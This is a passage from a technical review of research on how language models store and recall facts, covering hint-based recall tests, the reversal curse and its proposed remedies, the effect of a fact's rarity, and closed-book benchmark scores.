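The hint might help a model retrieve a link between the definition and the word. It might also let the model search its vocabulary for any word that starts with the right letter and roughly fits the definition, which Xia and colleagues call constrained search. A large model has certainly encountered the word "unilateralism", so the dispute is over whether it had linked the word to this meaning strongly enough to retrieve it when given the letter.

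Their test with invented words rules out one version of the search explanation, in which the models assemble arbitrary strings that match the hint. Given the first letter or character of a made-up word, the models produced that word in none of 1,600 English cases and 1 of 1,596 Chinese cases. But these results would be the same whether the models were recalling a stored answer or searching through real words, because such a search would not find invented words either, and a wrong letter would lead it to the wrong words.

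Decoys are more informative because they show how often a hint can produce a real word that is not the answer. For the same English definitions, the decoy's first letter produced the decoy 14–21% of the time, while the right word's first letter produced the right word 53–73% of the time. Tulving and Pearlstone similarly used word-association norms to estimate how much their students could have gained by guessing. But the decoys fit the definitions less well than the right answers do, so they may underestimate what a search could find.

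Xia and colleagues therefore compared right answers with decoys that fit equally well. In English, the hint led the models to produce the right word in 62% of cases and the decoy in 33%. This suggests that the models had some link to the right word beyond its general fit, but the test used only 44 definitions, and the plausible range for the difference is 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, the figures were 32% and 31%, so the hint may work entirely through search in that language. Even the English gap could come from other differences between the words, such as how common they are.

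It is also unclear how well the result carries over from vocabulary to other facts. When Xia and colleagues used the same method on 120 capital cities, 90 chemical elements and 90 two-digit multiplications, the correct hint recovered only 2.0% of the answers that the models had recognized but failed to produce, compared with 1.3% for a wrong hint. Multiplication is a poor test of memory because models would normally calculate a product instead of retrieving it. Each model failed on about 100 of the 300 items, and the paper does not break these failures down by type. If most were multiplications, the 2.0% figure provides very little evidence about capitals.

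### Supplying the first token of a fact

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which hints could also help with general-knowledge questions. The researchers started a model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish it. They tested 16 models with published weights, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions. Their main results exclude one-token answers because the hint would be the whole answer.

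Starting the response with the correct first token fixed 22% to 49% of errors, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 70B, it fixed 47% of 3,058 errors and made 4% of the previously right answers wrong. Starting with a random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 points on average. In further tests on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy and a generic opening made no difference, so the benefit depends on having the right token.

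However, Sok and colleagues point out that someone who knows that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without knowing the fact, and a token can reveal much more than a letter. The benefit also varied with how much of the answer the hint contained. For Llama 3.1 70B, the hint added 20 points to accuracy on a set of English questions but only 9 on the Russian versions, where the first token is often a single letter. That pattern is consistent with both guessing and memory, since a cue that matches more of a stored answer should be more effective.

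To separate the two explanations, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer. They tested each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's answer. A question about an Olympic host city might be given the start of "Paris" or the start of "London". They chose pairs so that the model initially gave both starts about the same probability, and used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's top candidates. If the first token merely narrows down the guesses, the model should be equally confident in continuing from either one.

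Each of the four models tested was more confident after the correct start in 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the models had some information connecting the question to the right answer, even when they had not been close to producing it. But the preference is modest, and a model that only vaguely associated Paris with early Olympic Games could show it too. The result is evidence against the models guessing from the answer type and the first token alone, but it does not rule out a search that uses partial knowledge.

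Sok and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answer, in which Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 different first characters. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one character led to a correct answer, but the model was usually more confident in its original answer. Supplying a first token therefore works as a test for a researcher who already knows the answer, but is much less useful for getting the model to find it. Xia and colleagues think that telling whether a successful hint caused retrieval or search would require detecting the right answer in the model's internal states before it receives the hint.

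## Facts recalled in one direction only: the reversal curse

A model trained on text in which A comes before B often can't produce A when a question supplies B, a failure Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. Unlike a hint, reversing a question adds no information, yet it can determine whether a model answers correctly.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reverse of a fact A R B, where R is the relation, as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. For example, the reverse of "Alice's husband is Bob" is "Bob's wife is Alice". "Paris is a city" has no such reverse because "a city" does not uniquely identify Paris, so a model that fails to answer "Paris" when given "a city" would not be making an error.

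### The experiments with invented celebrities

In their first experiment, Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities and something each was known for. For 30 of them, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description always came first, as with the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked about the facts in new wording. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion weights.

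| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because an exact match is harder to achieve with a whole description than with a name.

A model that scores zero could still have learned something if training made the right name more likely without making it the top answer. To check, the researchers gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and the difference was not significant in any of the 12 comparisons. In 11 of them, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. Each comparison covered only 30 names and could have missed a small effect, but there was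 no sign that training had strengthened the link from description to name.

Reverse accuracy was near zero even though the training data included a third group of celebrities described in both orders, which might have taught the model that such facts are reversible. Changing the training settings, switching to a Llama model and enlarging the dataset from about 3,000 to 40,000 examples also left it near zero.

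Another experiment used instructions instead of biographical facts. Some Llama models learned from instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer", and others from instructions that put the answer before the question. Both groups also saw 1,000 examples of the questions with their answers, which demonstrated what the instructions meant. The test used 100 other questions that had appeared only in the instructions. The first group answered more than 80% correctly and the second less than 7%, which is probably no better than chance.

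### Does it happen with real facts?

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people, without further training. They asked it to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for the child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success.

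The two percentages are not directly comparable. GPT-4 was asked the reverse question only for pairs it had already answered correctly in the other direction, so its direct score on those pairs is 100% by construction. Some of its failures may also have been refusals. The older Llama-1 models had no training that would make them refuse, and their answers did not determine which pairs were tested. They were also much better at naming the parent than the child. However, Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name appears in far fewer texts than Tom Cruise's, so a question that starts from her name might be harder even for a model that recalls facts equally well in both directions.

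Song lyrics avoid this problem, since neighbouring lines are about equally familiar and nearly always appear in the same order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, give an example from the US national anthem. GPT-4 could supply the line after "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", but when given that next line and asked what comes before it, it gave the wrong line. Differences in fame can't explain this error, though it is only one example and people find the task hard too.

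Two other lines of research found the same asymmetry. Berglund and colleagues describe work by Grosse and others that used influence functions to estimate how much adding a training example would change a model's output. Examples that matched the order of the prompt had far more influence than examples in the opposite order. This held for pretraining as well as fine-tuning, and for translation as well as facts, though the method relies on several approximations and the models were private. In Allen-Zhu and Li's work with invented biographies, models could hardly ever name a person from that person's attributes. Golovneva and colleagues repeated the test with all six attributes in the question, and a model with standard training gave the full name 0.0% of the time.

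### Models can reverse a fact they have just read

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared how well Gemini 1.5 Flash reverses facts given in its context with how well it reverses facts learned through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one copy on Berglund and colleagues' celebrity sentences and put all the same sentences into another copy's context. They then gave each copy a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right name and three wrong ones, without showing it the four options.

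The copy with the sentences in its context was almost always right. The fine-tuned copy was almost never right, scoring far below the 25% expected by chance. Whatever the question, it always chose names that had followed descriptions during training. It had learned which names tend to end such sentences, but not which name went with which description.

Putting the facts in context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when they were about made-up words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning also did better when the facts formed part of a larger structure. The researchers took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the vocabulary with nonsense words, and trained the model on short articles about it. Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped. A model that has learned "birds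 include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which makes "eagles are a type of bird" more likely. Pretraining data contains many such connected facts, so experiments with isolated sentences probably exaggerate the problem for well-documented subjects. These results come from one model released in 2024, although other researchers have seen the same basic difference between facts given in context and facts stored in the weights in several models.

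*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) uses controlled facts to separate whether a model has learned inverse relations from the order in which the facts appeared in training. Models that had learned the inverse relation still failed at reversal. Training on facts in both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

### Why training on one order leaves the other unchanged

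A very small model shows how this can happen. Suppose it knows only four people and consists of a table of scores, W. The row is the name in the question, the column is a possible answer, and the model turns a row of scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(W[x, y]) / Σ exp(W[x, z]), summed over every possible answer z

All the scores start at zero, so every answer has a probability of 25%. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" uses the usual penalty, −log P(Bob | Alice). One step of training changes each score in Alice's row by

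- step size × (1 − P(Bob | Alice)) for Bob
- −step size × P(y | Alice) for every other answer y

With a step size of 1, Bob's score rises by 0.75 and the others fall by 0.25. After one such step for Alice and one for Carol, whose husband is Dave, the table looks like this:

| Name in the question | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
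| Carol | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Dave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "Bob" given "Alice" has risen from 25% to 48%, and more training would bring it close to 100%. But the penalty depends only on the rows for Alice and Carol, so training on these two sentences will never change Bob's row. When asked for Bob's wife, the model still assigns Alice and Carol equal probability. Berglund and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-3, where the right name was no more probable than a random one.

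The toy leaves out the words "husband" and "wife", but adding them may not help. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, include the relation in a one-layer transformer and give the inverse relation exactly the opposite vector, so the model starts out with the information that the two relations are inverses. They prove that, under their simplifying assumptions, a model trained on one direction gives the right partner the same score as every other candidate in the reverse direction. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reaches a similar result by analysing how the weights change during training, and finds that increasing the weight from A to B does not increase the weight from B to A.

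Large models use the same weights for many names rather than a separate row for each, so a training step on Alice can affect what the model does with Bob. But the step need not move Bob towards Alice in particular. This fits the earlier account of recall, in which early layers gather attributes at the subject's name. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" rewards the model for recalling Bob at the word "Alice", but not for recalling Alice at "Bob".

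### Is the left-to-right objective to blame?

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace the problem to next-token prediction itself. The probability of two items appearing together can be split up in two ways:

P(A, B) = P(A) · P(B | A) = P(B) · P(A | B)

A perfect model of the text would get both versions right. Training that always predicts the later token from the earlier ones fits only the first. The second does follow from it mathematically:

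P(A | B) = P(A) · P(B | A) / Σ P(C) · P(B | C), summed over every possible first item C

A model that has learned the direct links therefore has enough information to work out the reverse ones, but only by checking every candidate C. To find who composed "Abyssal Melodies", it would have to go through every person it has learned about and recall what each one composed. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to do this in a single step.

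Kitouni and colleagues found that using larger models, training on reversed tokens, or simply letting a model attend in both directions did not solve the reversal curse. Training models to predict tokens in many different orders reduced it substantially.

However, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, got a standard left-to-right transformer to reverse facts by giving each entity its own vector instead of a name made of tokens. The training data contained some facts in both directions, so the model could learn the rule, and others in one direction only. To test the missing directions, they had the model rank every entity as a possible answer and scored it 1 if the right entity came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. The average score was between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the number of layers and entities. They reported the best result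 from each training run, which inflates the scores somewhat, but they are still very high. When the same entities had two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0.0%.

So predicting from left to right does not by itself make reversal impossible. Wang and Sun propose two reasons why names do. One is inconsistency: a model may represent a person in one way when reading the name, in its lower layers, and in another way when about to produce it, in its upper layers. What it learns about Bob as an answer then does not attach to Bob as a subject. The other is entanglement. If *a* and *b* are the vectors for two people, and α and β are the patterns of activity that their names cause in the layer below, one training step changes *a* by

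−η‖α‖² · ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) · ∂L/∂b

where L is the penalty and η the step size. The first term moves *a* in the direction that reduces the penalty. The second moves it because of what the model is learning about *b*, and is larger the more the two patterns overlap. Two people who share a surname will probably overlap, so learning about one disturbs the other.

To test these ideas, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the vector for the next entity instead of the tokens in its name. It could reverse facts, but did worse with more layers and with more entities sharing each name token. When 20 entities shared each token, the performance of the deeper versions dropped almost to zero. Adding a layer that kept the names apart improved performance considerably, but only in the model that already predicted vectors. These designs depended on knowing in advance where the model would represent each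 entity, so they are more useful as evidence about the cause than as a way to build a general language model.

Two other studies found that longer names make reversal harder. Golovneva and colleagues trained a small model on invented entities with names of two, three or five words and many examples of facts in both directions. With standard training, the model scored 0% every time. Ma and colleagues used a training method described below and reached nearly 100% on reverse questions when each name was a single token, about 50% with two tokens and 10% with three. The training objective gives a model no direct practice with the reverse order, and splitting names into tokens helps explain why the model can't make up for this by learning the general rule.

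### Is the reverse direction stored but not recalled?

A fine-tuned model can produce Daphne Barrington's description from her name, so the facts are stored by this report's definition. Whether the weights also contain a link from the description to the name that the model fails to use is less clear. Two studies use multiple-choice questions to argue that the weights do contain this link.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and tested them with open-ended questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows the range of results across the models when they were given the description and asked for the name.

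| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

In the first row, models that almost never produced the name could usually pick it out. Lin and colleagues conclude that the curse is more likely a weakness in recalling facts backwards than a failure to understand that the name and description refer to the same person.

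The second row is stranger, because these models could answer the open question but did no better than chance when the right name was among the options. Lin and colleagues explain both rows by a tendency to start recall from names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. After name-first training, 82–97% of the facts they wrote for these questions began with a name, even though the questions began with a description. After description-first training, a model that starts from a name cannot recall the fact and may make something up. One wrote that Xavier Pendleton, a wrong option, had composed "Abyssal Melodies". Training for 20 passes over the data instead of 3 did not remove this tendency, and training on sample multiple-choice questions helped only with the people in those samples.

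This habit weakens the case for a stored reverse link. If a multiple-choice question lists four names, a model can recall what each person is known for and compare it with the description. This requires only the direct links, and the model doesn't have to search through every possible name. Lampinen and colleagues' test supports this reading. It used the same celebrities and also compared four names, but the model did not see the names before continuing the description, and after fine-tuning it got almost none right. The two studies used different models and training, so the comparison is only suggestive, but seeing the names seems to matter a great deal.

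The WikiProfile results have the same problem. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. But in multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without a link in both directions should struggle with reverse questions in any format, so the curse must be a failure of recall. However, a model shown four bands can recall where each one played its first gig, which requires only the direct link. A first-letter hint would be a fairer test, because one letter does not give the model a name to look up.

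GPT-5's gap of 9 points is also far smaller than the near-total failure in the fine-tuning experiments. WikiProfile labels a question as the reverse based on the order in a single Wikipedia article, and other texts may well give the same fact in the opposite order. A model may therefore have learned both links for many of these facts, with the reverse one weaker, so "stored but not recalled" could be a fair description. That description fits the invented celebrities less well, because their correct names were no more probable than random ones and the multiple-choice successes have a simpler explanation.

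### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to train on the missing order. Golovneva and colleagues did this automatically by training on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards. Reversing all the words would turn "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which the model could not easily connect to the original name. One version therefore reverses the sentence but keeps names whole. Another cuts the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reverses the order of the segments but not the words inside them. The table gives accuracy on reverse questions about invented celebrities for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights.

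| Fine-tuning method | Trained on name first | Trained on description first |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Also backwards, names kept whole | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Also backwards, in random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Accuracy on direct questions barely changed. In the second column, keeping names whole made little difference because the model had to produce a description, and the method had scrambled the descriptions. Recall in reverse seems to depend on which pieces of text survive intact. The biography results confirm this. Reversing every word let the model recover the person's last name in 99.3% of cases but never the full name. Keeping names whole let it recover the full name in 99.0% of cases and the last name alone in 0.3%. No version could identify a person from a birth date alone.

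The gains were smaller in pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them to name a celebrity given a parent, counting a question as correct if at least one of ten attempts was right. Standard training scored 3.9%. Reverse training scored 10.4% when 5% of the reversed text kept names whole and the rest was reversed word by word. Both models were trained with the same amount of computation, so the reverse-trained one saw half as much distinct text. On common benchmarks, the random-segment version of reverse training averaged 48.8%, compared with 49.4% for standard training with the same computation and 47.5% for standard training on the same text. Reverse training therefore seems most useful when developers have enough computing power but are short of text.

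Lampinen and colleagues had a model write the missing sentences. Because the model could reverse facts in its context, they prompted it to rephrase the training sentences and draw inferences from them, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. On the invented celebrities, the fine-tuned model did about as well as one with all the sentences in its context.

Other remedies change the training objective. In masked training, the model fills in hidden words using the words on both sides, so it sometimes has to predict the first item in a fact from the second. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares masked training in models that can attend to words on both sides with a version for ordinary left-to-right models, which read a sentence with some words hidden and then produce the complete sentence. In both versions, the training data also contained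 other facts in both directions. Models trained the standard way scored near 0% on the directions missing from the data.

| Facts | Attention in both directions | Left to right, with masked copies | First item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple made-up relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows results for a version of the training that could hide the relation or the second item but never the first. The model then failed completely at reversal. Attending in both directions is therefore not enough for reversal, and training must also require the model to predict the first item at some point.

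This may help explain conflicting reports about diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens in many different orders. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* treats them as a partial solution. But *DiffER* (2026) reports that one such model collapsed on direct reversal, and attributes this to names being split into tokens, training data that mostly runs in one direction, and too little variety in the examples of each relation. In the terms of *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a model may be able to express the reverse link but fail to reach it from the question. Filling in the blank in "___'s husband is Bob" trains the model to predict Alice, but "Who is Bob's wife?" puts Bob in a different position and uses a different word for the relation.

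Ma and colleagues' method, the identity bridge, never shows the model the reversed fact. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented couples, using three kinds of sentence:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The last two sentences add no information about who is married to whom, but accuracy on questions like "Who is Bob's wife?" rose from about zero to about 50%. In the toy table, such sentences would force high scores for Alice given Alice and for Bob given Bob. Training tends to find the simplest table that fits all the examples. Ma and colleagues prove that, in their one-layer model, this simplest table also has a higher score for Alice given Bob.

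The method is fragile. It needed six copies of the first sentence for every copy of the others. When the researchers replaced the second sentence with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse facts. It also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating the last name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on a training setting that keeps weights small. It is also debatable how far the method escapes the need to practise the reverse direction, because the second sentence makes the model produce "Alice" from a description of Bob. The model therefore again has to predict the first item, as it did in every successful run of masked training.

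### One fact or two?

A person who understands that Alice is married to Bob can use that one fact to answer both who Alice's spouse is and who Bob's is. A model that answers both questions after one of these remedies might also be using one fact, or it might have learned two separate associations. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the internal state of each of their successful models just before it answered a direct question and just before it answered the reverse one. If both answers came from one shared representation, the two states should be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts, but they were not.

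The states could still be far apart but connected in a regular way if the model applied the same reversal operation to every fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this by training a simple probe to distinguish the difference between the states for a fact and its reverse from the difference between the states for two separate facts. In the left-to-right models, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the models that attend in both directions, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same subject. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

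That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The probe could detect only linear relationships, as the researchers point out. They also measured one state just before the answer "Bob" and the other just before "Alice", and different answers would make the states differ even if both drew on the same stored fact. A stronger test would change the stored fact in one direction and check whether the other direction changes too. Berglund and colleagues mention earlier work of this kind on ordinary models, in which editing a fact in one direction did not change it in the other.

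Separate entries would also explain why the curse is hard to notice in everyday use. Well-known facts appear on the internet many times and in both orders, so a model can learn each direction. A fact that appears in only one document will often appear in only one order.

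## Rare facts

Some facts appear in thousands of web documents, others in only one or two. Language models do much worse on questions about the rarer facts, and researchers first thought this was because the models hadn't learned them. Newer tests on larger models suggest that the weights store many rare facts that the models fail to recall when asked directly.

### Accuracy rises with the number of documents

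Kandpal and colleagues measured how rare a fact is by counting the training documents that mention both the main item in a question and its answer. They took the questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and found the documents by running software that recognizes people, places and other named things over 2.1 terabytes of training text. The count is rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one of the counted documents for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

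BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 documents relevant to the question, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. Questions about rarer facts do not seem to be harder in themselves. People who answered Natural Questions with the relevant text in front of them were most accurate on questions about the rarest facts, and GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern when given the right Wikipedia paragraph.

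To test whether the documents cause the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that matched one of them (about 30% of C4), and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell a lot on questions with many matching documents, but hardly changed on questions with only a few, because the original model had already got most of those wrong.

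This is good evidence that a model is more likely to answer correctly when it has seen more documents about a fact, but it does not show why the original model failed on rare facts. The retrained model could not have learned a fact if all the documents about it had been removed. The original model did about as badly on questions about the rarest facts, but it would have done so whether it lacked those facts or had stored them and couldn't recall them.

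### The capacity explanation

*When Not to Trust Language Models* used a measure of rarity that is easier to compute, the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Its test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions generated from a public database of facts. Each of the 16 relations it covers has a fixed template, such as "Who was the director of" followed by a film. The best of the ten models, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects it scored 19%, while GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%. Larger models did much better on popular subjects but little better on obscure ones.

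Both groups took these results to mean that models have trouble storing rare facts in their weights. The PopQA researchers expected larger models to memorize somewhat less popular facts, but not much of the long tail at any practical size. Kandpal and colleagues found more benefit from size, but still extrapolated that BLOOM would need over a quintillion (10¹⁸) weights to match people on questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, though their introduction gives a quadrillion as an example. Both groups recommended letting models look up rare facts instead.

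A shortage of space does not easily explain the quintillion figure. Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* estimates that models can store two bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a quintillion weights could store about 100,000 times as much data as all the text that Kandpal and colleagues searched. The estimate comes from small models and invented facts, so it may not apply at this scale, but the mismatch is enormous. Kandpal and colleagues' trend line tracks accuracy on closed-book questions, which depends on recall as well as storage.

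PopQA also gave an early sign that recall mattered. GPT-3 was noticeably more accurate when it wrote a background passage from its own weights before answering, although it still did poorly on less popular subjects.

### Storage and recall measured separately

Calderon and colleagues could separate the two because WikiProfile tests each fact with and without its source passage. They compared facts from the least viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with those from the most viewed fifth. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro without thinking. The third row is the product of the first two.

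| | Least viewed pages | Most viewed pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 points |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 points |
| All facts both stored and recalled directly | 59.8% | 84.2% | 24.4 points |

The second row excludes facts that the model has not stored, because it can't recall them and each would otherwise also count as a recall failure. This makes it possible to estimate how much missing facts and failed recall each contribute. If Gemini stored rare facts as often as popular ones but still recalled the same share of those it stored, the bottom-left figure would rise only from 59.8% to 63.0%. If it instead recalled stored rare facts as often as stored popular ones, the figure would rise to 79.9%.

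Guessing from the passage probably does not explain why stored rare facts appear harder to recall than stored common ones. If both were equally easy to recall, Gemini would have stored only about 71% of the rare facts. It would also have had to guess about four-fifths of the rest from their passages, and those guesses would have been wrongly counted as stored facts.

WikiProfile's unequal pass rules are a more serious problem because they exaggerate differences in recall between groups of facts. If Gemini had a 93% chance of passing each task for a popular fact and a 77% chance for a rare one, and the tasks were independent, it would be counted as storing about 99.5% of popular facts and 94.7% of rare ones, close to the real figures. But it would be counted as knowing only 75% and 35%. The real gap in knowledge is smaller because results on different questions are not independent. Even so,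 rarity could make every task harder by a similar amount and still produce a small gap in storage and a large one in recall.

The table therefore gives stronger support to the claim that Gemini has stored most of these rare facts than to the claim that rarity harms recall more than storage. Rare facts may be stored weakly, so that a model needs more help to produce them. Thinking helps Gemini more with rare facts than with popular ones, which also suggests that many of the failures are recoverable.

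### Why small models still lack rare facts

For ten of the 13 models, the gap between popular and rare facts was substantially larger in recall than in storage. The exceptions were the Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion weights. The 4-billion-weight model stored only 43% of all the facts in WikiProfile, and its storage gap was much wider than Gemini's.

Small models probably know fewer rare facts because they have less room, and training fills it with common facts first. Learning a fact that appears in a thousand documents reduces the training penalty on all thousand, while learning one that appears in two documents reduces it on only two. A model with more weights can store the rarer facts too. The PopQA researchers similarly predicted that larger models would learn less popular facts, although the largest models seem to have learned far more of the rare facts on Wikipedia than the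 researchers expected.

Looking only at stored facts can also make a small model's recall gap seem narrower. The few rare facts it has stored are probably the ones it learned best, so they should be easier to recall than the rare facts that only a larger model stores.

Calderon and colleagues say their results complement the capacity explanation. Models from 2022 may well have lacked many of the facts they got wrong. But factors other than size also matter for rare facts, since WikiExpert-8B outscored a much larger Llama model on SimpleQA.

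### How rarity could make a stored fact harder to recall

A rare fact usually appears in fewer wordings in the training text. The most direct evidence that this matters is that small models trained on the invented biographies recalled far more when each person's biography came in varied versions. WikiProfile can't show whether the same is true of frontier models, because it varies the wording of the question but not the wording of the training text.

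A common answer may also score higher than the right one. Suppose the words "medieval Italian poet" give Florence a score of 3 and Siena a score of 1, and Cecco Angiolieri's name adds 1 to Siena because the model has weakly linked him to the city. If these are the only candidates, softmax converts the scores to probabilities of 73% for Florence and 27% for Siena. A passage about Cecco's life might add another 2 to Siena, which would reverse the percentages. The link between Cecco and Siena is the same in both cases, but it makes Siena the more likely answer only when the passage adds to its score.

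On PopQA, models often fell back on the most common answer for a relation, such as "red" when asked what color something is. But a model that had stored nothing about the object would do that too. Sok and colleagues' experiment with first characters is more informative, because the model could often produce the right answer but usually gave a wrong one instead. This shows that answers compete, but not that the competition is worse for rare facts.

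Finally, the words in the question may be only weakly linked to the answer. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the question's main entity and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either one alone no longer predicted accuracy. Text about Siena doesn't help a model recall Cecco's birthplace unless some of it also mentions Cecco. This result could mean that the link is weak or that it is missing. The probes on invented biographies come closer to showing a misplaced link, where the model connects the employer to earlier details instead of to the name. Short questions usually leave out such details, though a Wikipedia passage may supply them.

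These causes are hard to separate in ordinary training data. An extra document about Cecco might add a new wording, strengthen the link from his name to Siena, and make Siena more likely relative to Florence. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment removed all of these benefits at once, so it shows that frequency matters but not which benefit matters most.

### Limits of these measures of rarity

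Some sources contain rarer facts than even the least viewed Wikipedia pages. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training data, and other websites copy or paraphrase it. WikiProfile also takes its facts only from article opening summaries of at least 50 words. The 94.5% storage rate for these facts is therefore weak evidence of how often models store a detail that appears once in a local newspaper or a company's accounts.

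Page views measure how many people read an article, not how often the training text states a particular fact. A popular singer's page can contain an obscure fact about an early recording session. A page may also attract many readers because of a recent film, even though older training text rarely mentions its subject. Calderon and colleagues expect a more direct measure of frequency to show larger differences. This is reasonable if page views are just a noisy measure of frequency, but checking it would require training data, which the developers of most frontier models do not publish.

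### What current benchmark scores say about storage

SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions published by Google, is one of the main closed-book tests. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the original writers looked for questions that were difficult for GPT-4, and later filtering partly favored those difficult for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

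AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers more specialized subjects, including law, health and software engineering. Each model answers the current version's 3,000 open questions once, without tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results from autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Gemini 3 Pro led an earlier version with 56% accuracy, but the results are not comparable because the new version drops questions that had become too easy.

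The answers are mostly hard to guess, so a correct one is good evidence that the model has stored the fact. Accuracy gives a rough minimum for how many facts it has stored. Fable 5.1 has probably stored at least about two-thirds of the facts in AA-Omniscience, but its score is compatible with having stored nearly all of them. However, a second model may answer some of the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the earlier Claude Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on 9% of them.

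Models also differ in how readily they guess. Fable 5.1's net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and left 10% unanswered or only partly answered. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left more than a third unanswered or only partly answered. Some of the answers it withheld might have been correct.

Epoch AI found that declining to answer could badly distort models' scores on SimpleQA Verified. When its researchers asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, the researchers began telling models that a wrong answer carried no penalty and that a guess was more useful than "I don't know". Across the retested models, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired the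 old scores.

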